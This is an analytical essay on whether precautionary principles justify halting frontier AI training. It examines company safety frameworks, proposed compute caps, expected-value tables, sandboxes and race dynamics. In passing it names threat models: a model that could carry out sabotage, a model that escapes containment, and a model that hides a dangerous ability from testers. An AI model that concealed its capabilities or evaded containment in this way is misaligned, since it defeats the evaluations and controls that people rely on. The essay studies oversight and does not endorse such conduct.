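### Anthropic's retreat from an unconditional pause

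Anthropic's earlier policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), came closer to strong precaution. It publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the older commitment to pause and call the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet.

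The current version has four capability thresholds:

- **Known weapons:** the model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons.
- **New weapons:** the model can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind.
- **Sabotage:** people rely heavily on the model, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage that permanently raises the odds of a later catastrophe.
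- **Automated research:** the model can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI has probably helped double the pace of progress.

For each threshold, Anthropic separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it recommends that any developer at the fourth threshold make a strong argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic itself plans to keep detailed records of AI development, test its models' alignment, work on much stronger security and submit its risk reports to outside review. It says it cannot promise to meet the industry-wide standard alone.

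Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. In the first, it has, or is about to have, a model past the fourth threshold and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will have one soon. It must then wait until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make that case. It must then match their precautions.

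If Anthropic can't tell what its competitors are doing, neither promise applies. This reverses the usual role of uncertainty in a precautionary principle, because a lack of evidence removes the duty to delay. The first promise is also unlikely to apply when, as Dario Amodei wrote in November 2026, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic remains free to pause in other situations and says it would strongly consider doing so.

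The forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, whose author led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, defends the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast". As the post points out, Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers made none. But a company that expects commercial pressure to affect its judgement still has a reason to fix its limits in advance.

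Some parts of Anthropic's policy have become stronger. The company must publish a risk report every three to six months that covers important internal models as well as public ones and explains whether the benefits justify the risks. If it goes ahead mainly because other companies' models already create similar dangers, its board and an independent trust must both approve the report. The trust can also demand an outside review.

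### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. The September 2025 version requires a review of the safety case before the external launch of a model that has reached a relevant level. It extends these reviews to large-scale internal deployment for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and adds a level for harmful manipulation. The main requirements still concern protecting model weights and deploying models safely, and training a more capable model does not by itself require permission.

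### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. None of these steps limits training. Auditors could discover that a company is ignoring its own rules during a training run, but whether the run had to stop would still depend on those rules.

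| Rule | Harm threshold | What triggers it | Stages covered | What it orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Systemic risk, with no fixed number | 10^25 operations for assessment; unacceptable risk for restrictions | Development, release and use, with a gap for purely internal models | Fix the problem before going ahead |
| SB 53, and RAISE from 2027 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | 10^26 operations; a foreseeable and material risk | All stages, including internal use in SB 53 | Publish a framework, follow it and report |
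| OpenAI | Thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars | High or Critical capability | Deployment at High; development too at Critical | Safeguards, with a halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified them |
| Anthropic | Existential or globally destabilising harm | Four capability thresholds | All stages | Safeguards and risk reports; delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Google DeepMind | Severe harm | Critical capability levels | Mainly deployment, with some internal use | Secure the weights and review the safety case |
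| White House accord | None in the announced steps | Company participation | Company-wide controls | Safety teams, auditors and minimum standards |

### Does the evidence arrive in time?

AI laws and company safety frameworks are less demanding than a strong precautionary principle. Most let a training run go ahead and impose restrictions once tests suggest a dangerous capability. Waiting for this evidence avoids banning harmless models, but developers can't fully test a model until they have trained it. Forecasts and tests of partly trained models help only if capabilities develop roughly as expected.

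Tests can also give unclear results, and findings can be published late. Anthropic (2026) decided in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. On November 5, METR published its finding that Anthropic's July 15 models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold, just over 16 weeks after the July date. METR considered the risk from those models low, so the delay probably did little harm, but 16 weeks could be far too long with more dangerous models.

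Anthropic has partly dealt with this problem by letting forecasts trigger its automated-research threshold, which is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate. If a combined measure of computing power and efficiency used to grow ninefold in a year, it would now have to grow about 81-fold, which is two years' growth in one. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 filing in which Anthropic says it has met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain about this. Acting on the forecast is more precautionary than waiting for a model that meets the threshold. But the forecast mainly triggers better security, monitoring and outside review, and Anthropic can keep training in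 the meantime.

Developers mainly reply that stopping alone could make the world less safe. Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do useful safety research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can make the risks very small. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

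The argument about competitors is serious, because a precaution that gives the lead to reckless developers might increase the danger. It is a weaker defence of industry-wide rules that let everyone continue, since those rules could bind the competitors too. The claim that careful work can make the risks very small also needs evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimistic view more than he argues for it. A promise to stop once safety looks impossible also leaves the burden of proof with those who think safety is impossible.

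Amodei accepts that development has to slow down, and he proposes laws that would limit its pace. Anthropic has also voluntarily taken a precaution at the training stage, before any proof of harm. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure model weights and improve alignment, although no security incident had prompted the delay. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the delay helped staff find and fix over 18,000 security issues, and Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

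Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models, and says it may lengthen this period over time. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe choice is to stop the car. He imagines that a self-improving AI might need six more generations to reach a dangerous level. Waiting 14 days after each would add at most 84 days, compared with the almost a year and a half that 90-day waits could add.

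## Do the narrowed principles condemn frontier training, or only particular deployments?

AI laws and company frameworks mostly let developers train a model and then restrict what they do with it. Most narrowed precautionary principles support a similar approach, but only if developers can contain a dangerous model after training it. If they can't, the reasons for not releasing the model are also reasons for not training it.

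### The case for allowing training

A developer can delete every copy of a model that turns out to be dangerous until it publishes the weights, someone steals them, or the model escapes. Before then, the main cost of a mistaken training run is the money spent on it.

Training also produces information, because researchers can test a finished model's abilities, look for signs that it pursues unintended goals, and try out safeguards on it. A halt to all frontier training would have less option value if it kept researchers from learning about dangers that appear only in stronger models.

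The losses from halting matter most for Gardiner's version of maximin, which applies only when people care little about the gains they would give up. Even people who want to restrict AI development may expect those gains to be large. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin 2026) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who supports a ban on superintelligence until it is safe but thinks advances in AI could help solve major global problems.

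Forecasters already use AI to predict hurricanes, and doctors use it to help diagnose disease. They could keep using their current systems if frontier training halted, and a cap on general-purpose models could exempt specialised ones. People would lose whatever benefits stronger general-purpose models would have added. Nobody can measure that loss in advance, but if each new generation of models helped researchers develop better medicines, for example, people would lose a great deal from a halt lasting decades, and Gardiner's condition would fail.

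The condition is easier to meet for a slowdown. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes Amodei's argument that slowing self-improving AI from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" sacrifices little strategic advantage. He was writing about competition between countries, but his reasoning partly applies to medicine too. A six-month delay postpones the benefits by about six months, a much smaller sacrifice than a delay of decades.

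### The case for stopping before training

The strongest reason to restrict training itself is that developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) points out that nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities, and concludes that governments have to stop developers before a system with those capabilities exists. Once it does, governments must control the computers that could run it as well as those that could train another, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

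A rule that covers only release also applies too late to prevent theft of a model or dangerous internal use, including using it to build a stronger model.

Each run may also make later runs harder to stop. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^24 in a little over four years. Many more groups could then afford the training, and inspectors would have to watch many more computers. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress.

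Money creates a similar problem. Martin notes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public at valuations of over a trillion dollars, and that investment in AI could reach 2.5% of US GDP in 2027. If a government stopped training then, it would hurt far more investors and workers than if it had done so five years earlier. Still, both companies put large training runs on hold in 2026, so developers can stop for at least weeks, though nobody knows whether they could stop for years.

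Any single run affects this problem only slightly, so a regulator who assesses runs one at a time will probably ignore it. Stefánsson's pesticide example raises the same difficulty, because dangers that look acceptable separately can be unacceptable together. The argument therefore supports a limit on the whole series of runs better than it supports a ban on the next one.

### Proposals to cap training

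Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe. By superintelligence they mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They propose an international agreement, led by the United States and China, with two limits on the computation used in a training run:

- Above 10^24 operations, countries would prohibit the run.
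- Between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, developers would need approval, and inspectors would monitor the run.

Smaller runs would need neither approval nor monitoring. The upper limit is a tenth of the European threshold for assessing systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold for frontier models. It would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained with about 4 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using existing models, but countries would track AI chips and restrict research into better training methods. Nobody could keep, outside a monitored facility, more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025.

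*Taking control* (2023) had already recommended 10^24 as the starting point for a global moratorium, with a lower threshold above which regulators would supervise development. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) compares several such proposals, including one from the campaign group PauseAI that would set the limit at 10^25. It describes computation as an initial filter for models that may be dangerous. Regulators can use such a filter to decide which models to examine, but they need a stronger reason for a prohibition.

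For Scher and colleagues, that reason is mainly a high estimate of risk. They write that "a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable", and they think developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe before building it. At 10%, ordinary expected-value reasoning supports very expensive precautions without a precautionary principle. The figure is open to dispute, since only 38% of respondents in the survey they cite put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or higher.

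They also compare AI with nuclear power, where regulators impose strict measures against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. The comparison supports strict safety rules more directly than it supports a ban, since regulators allow nuclear plants that meet the rules to operate. Scher and colleagues would reply that nobody yet knows what rules would make superintelligence safe.

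The proposal uses an estimate of risk to justify a halt, and a precautionary principle to decide where the halt should begin. Nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, and the proposal treats setting the limit too high as much worse than setting it too low, so it sets the limit low. It also considers the drawbacks, including lost benefits, the surrender of America's lead and new powers that governments could abuse.

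The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* contains no estimate. More than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities had signed it when it appeared on October 22, 2025, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), and it later collected over 71,000 signatures. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do so safely and keep control, and the public strongly supports development.

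The statement resembles the ruin principle of Taleb and colleagues because its demand for consensus puts the burden of proof on developers, as strong precaution does, but for only one technology. However, its preamble lists losses of freedom and economic obsolescence alongside extinction, and its demand for public support is more about democracy than precaution. Hardin quotes one signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who denies that the statement is a ban "in the usual sense" and calls it a requirement for adequate safety measures. Russell justifies it by saying that developers themselves see a significant chance of extinction, so at least one prominent supporter does rely on an estimate.

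The statement doesn't condemn all frontier training. Its supporters want AI tools for medicine, energy and education, and most training runs would not produce superintelligence. But it doesn't specify how to tell in advance which ones might.

A bill in the US Congress goes further. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). A narrowed principle can hardly justify making the ban permanent. If researchers later showed that they could control superintelligence, the threat would no longer be credible, but the ban would still forgo the benefits.

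### A worked comparison

A simple example shows how much the case for halting depends on the probability of catastrophe, the size of the loss and the quality of the safeguards. Suppose a developer can either halt, train a model and keep it under tight control (gated training), or train it and publish the weights. The numbers measure how much each outcome matters.

| Option | No catastrophe | Catastrophe | Worst outcome |
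|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gated training | +80 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Training with open release | +100 | −1,000 | −1,000 |

Maximin favours halting, because 0 is better than −1,000. If p is the probability of catastrophe, gated training has an expected value of:

80(1 − p) − 1,000p = 80 − 1,080p

This is positive when p is below about 7.4%, so gated training is then better than halting. At the 10% that Scher and colleagues use, gated training has an expected value of −28, so halting is better even without special caution.

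In the example so far, gating leaves the probability of catastrophe unchanged. That would make gating pointless, because open release would bring larger benefits at the same risk. If gating instead removes all of the risk, gated training is worth a certain 80 and open release is worth 100 − 1,100p, so open release is better only if p is below about 1.8%. Maximin now favours gated training over halting, because the worst outcome of gated training is 80.

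A loss of 1,000 is only 12.5 times the benefit of gated training, which seems far too small for human extinction. If the loss is 1,000,000, the 7.4% falls to 0.008% and the 1.8% to 0.002%.

Suppose a regulator can defend a range of 0.1% to 5% for p, the probability of catastrophe without effective gating. Some of the verdicts hold for every value in that range.

| Comparison | Loss | Effect of gating | Break-even probability | Better option from 0.1% to 5% |
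|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated training or halting | 1,000 | Removes no risk | 7.4% | Gated training |
| Open release or gated training | 1,000 | Removes all risk | 1.8% | Depends on the probability |
| Gated training or halting | 1,000,000 | Removes no risk | 0.008% | Halting |
| Open release or gated training | 1,000,000 | Removes all risk | 0.002% | Gated training |

The second comparison is the only one the range doesn't settle. A cautious regulator could settle it with gamma-maximin, which picks the option whose lowest expected value across the range is highest. That value is 80 for gated training and 45 for open release, so the rule favours gating.

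The choice between gated training and halting depends heavily on the size of the loss. If gating removes no risk, then across the whole range of probabilities, training is better when the loss is below 1,520 and halting is better when it is above about 80,000. Between those figures, people would need a better estimate of the probability to choose.

Real safeguards will remove only some of the risk. With a loss of 1,000,000, gated training is better than halting only if the remaining probability is below 0.008%. Gating would have to remove more than 92% of the risk if p is 0.1%, and more than 99.84% if p is 5%. A regulator worried about extinction should ask developers for evidence that their safeguards are this good, and current tests can't provide it. But the difficulty of meeting this standard is also a reason to apply it only to models that could plausibly cause extinction.

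### Contained trials

A contained trial falls between halting and full deployment. Financial regulators have run such trials for years in regulatory sandboxes, where a company tests a new product for a limited time and at a limited scale while the regulator watches. The European AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI (*Robust Technology Regulation*, 2024).

A regulator can mistakenly allow a dangerous product or ban a safe one. If the first mistake would be vastly worse, the regulator should ban the product immediately, because no realistic test result would be reassuring enough to justify allowing it. But a small trial limits the damage a dangerous product can do, so the regulator can wait for evidence before deciding.

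In the example, with a loss of 1,000 and a 5% chance of catastrophe, gated training without a trial has an expected value of 26. Suppose a trial costs nothing, never flags a safe model, and catches 90% of dangerous models, limiting the loss from each to 50. The expected value then rises to about 69. A trial that could not distinguish dangerous models from safe ones would only delay the decision.

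*Robust Technology Regulation* gives a formal argument for adjusting the limits of a sandbox only when the regulator becomes more or less optimistic about safety. By this standard, a developer should not get permission to expand a trial just because a competitor has released a similar model. OpenAI's framework does not meet the standard, because it lets the company relax its requirements in response to a competitor.

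Sandboxes work best when people know what the product is for. If 50 hospitals try out a diagnostic system, regulators can list the likely errors and estimate the harm each would cause. They can't make such a list for a general-purpose model, because its users include careless people and criminals as well as doctors, and a trial in 50 hospitals reveals little about what criminals would do with the model. Regulators can run a useful trial of a particular application, but a trial can't show that the underlying model is safe for every use.

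A trial of a finished model also begins too late if the danger comes from training or internal use. The nearest equivalent to a trial for training is to increase the size of runs gradually, leaving time between them to test the model and improve containment. This is more informative than a halt and less dangerous than a sudden jump in capability. It still fails if a dangerous ability appears abruptly, or if a model hides the ability from testers.

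### When other developers continue

In the example, halting was certain to have a value of 0, which is realistic only if everyone halts. If one developer stops and the others continue, it may suffer the catastrophe anyway and get none of the benefits. The worst outcome of halting is then −1,000, the same as for training, so maximin no longer favours halting. Gardiner's version supports neither option, because halting no longer guarantees an acceptable minimum.

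*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) uses a mathematical model of a race between two developers to show how perverse this can be. Suppose the winner gains 100, the loser gains nothing, and there is a 5% chance that the winning system causes a catastrophe in which each developer loses 1,000.

| What one developer does | Expected value if the loss is 1,000 | Expected value if the loss is 1,000,000 |
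|---|---|---|
| Deploys first | 45 | −49,905 |
| Lets the rival deploy first | −50 | −50,000 |
| Holds back, and so does the rival | 0 | 0 |

In both columns, a developer's payoff is 95 higher if it deploys first than if its rival does. The size of the catastrophe does not affect this difference, because each developer suffers the loss whoever causes it. Both developers therefore race, although both would be better off if neither did. Tan also concludes that smaller disasters would not stop the race, since the winner would still take everything.

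The result depends on the chance of catastrophe being the same whichever developer wins. Suppose one developer joining the race raises the total chance from 5% to 6%, perhaps because its rival then takes fewer safety precautions. With a loss of 1,000,000, joining adds 10,000 to the expected loss for a prize of less than 100, so the developer should stay out even if nobody else does. If a careful developer would instead lower the chance to 4% by winning, it should join. AI companies tend to believe they are in this position, but they can't all be more careful than their rivals.

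Tan suggests changing the incentives: governments could make developers liable for the damage, including the rival's losses, or the winner could promise to share the prize. Tan accepts that nobody could collect damages after human extinction. But liability could still deter a developer beforehand, because the same failures of control could cause smaller disasters, after which courts would still exist.

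An enforceable agreement would restore the original choice, in which halting is worth 0. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that an agreement between the two countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years. Even six months could be useful if researchers had a specific problem to solve, but if they learned nothing in that time, a unilateral pause would only change who built the dangerous system first.

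Many people in the industry accept that they need to coordinate. In June 2026, Anthropic said that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing development, with ways for developers to check that their rivals had stopped (Chan and O'Brien, 2026, *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*). OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. In September, the four biggest AI companies all endorsed slower development, within nine hours of each other (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

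Amodei had prompted those endorsements with a plan that *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) summarises in three steps. Companies would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to include authoritarian countries. A company can take only the first step on its own, and Anthropic immediately committed to doing so.

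Martin compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither will slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. Under a narrowed principle, this is a good excuse for not halting alone but a poor one for refusing to negotiate, because the companies give up little by seeking an agreement, and it may be the only way to make a halt effective.

### Three choices under four principles

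Whether a principle forbids training depends partly on the alternative. People would give up everything that new models would add if none were trained, but only some time and money if the same model were trained with better containment. Gardiner's condition that people care little about the gains they give up can therefore fail for a ban on training and still hold for a rule requiring containment.

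The table applies four principles to three choices. "A stated capability" means a capability that makes catastrophe credible, such as the ability to do a developer's research without human help. Each verdict holds only if the premise beside it is true.

| Principle | Training any frontier model | Training past a stated capability without containment | Releasing the weights of a model past that capability |
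|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin with Gardiner's conditions | Permits, if people care a lot about what new models would add | Forbids, if containment costs little | Forbids, if hosting the model keeps most of the benefits |
| Option value | Permits, if developers can test and delete a model before it does lasting harm | Postpones, if containment is likely to improve | Postpones, if hosted use reveals the dangers |
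| Steel's proportionality | Permits, if controls meet the safety target at a lower cost than a ban | Forbids, if there is a plausible mechanism for catastrophe | Forbids, if withholding the weights creates no comparable danger |
| Lexical priority | Forbids, if halting makes catastrophe even slightly less likely | Forbids, if containment makes catastrophe less likely | Forbids, if hosting is safer than release |

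Only lexical priority forbids frontier training in general, but it would require careful developers to keep training if their halting would leave the field to reckless ones and so make catastrophe more likely. Maximin without Gardiner's conditions would also forbid training in the original example, because the worst outcome of halting is less bad than that of any other option.

Some supporters of maximin want much less than this. Tokson uses it to defend laws such as SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers. If a halt would remove the worst case and safety requirements would only make it less likely, strict maximin requires the halt. Tokson can stop at safety requirements only if he gives weight to AI's benefits or doubts that a halt would work. He allows that the benefits could outweigh the harms, so his position is closer to Gardiner's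 than to strict maximin. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) likewise argues that the precautionary principle in international law could require countries to regulate the existential threat from AI, and regulation can mean much less than a ban.

The case against releasing weights is the most secure of the three, because hosting the same model preserves most of its benefits and the developer can still release the weights later. In the example, gating gives up 20 of the 100. The strongest objection is that open models help defenders, as Moonshot argues. That could change the conclusion for a model whose main danger is hacking, if it would help defenders more than attackers. The objection is less persuasive for biological weapons, since people can't update their immune systems as quickly as their software. For models too weak to pose a credible risk of catastrophe, none of these principles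 except perhaps lexical priority gives a reason to withhold the weights.

The middle column is the hardest to turn into a rule. A developer can't be certain that a model will pass the stated capability until it has been trained, so regulators have to rely on forecasts, early tests or the amount of computation. They would need a margin for error, and any computation threshold would have to fall as training methods improved. If adequate containment turned out to be impossible, a ban on training past that capability without containment would become a ban on training past it at all. Gardiner's condition would then be in doubt again, because people would be giving up everything the stronger models could do.
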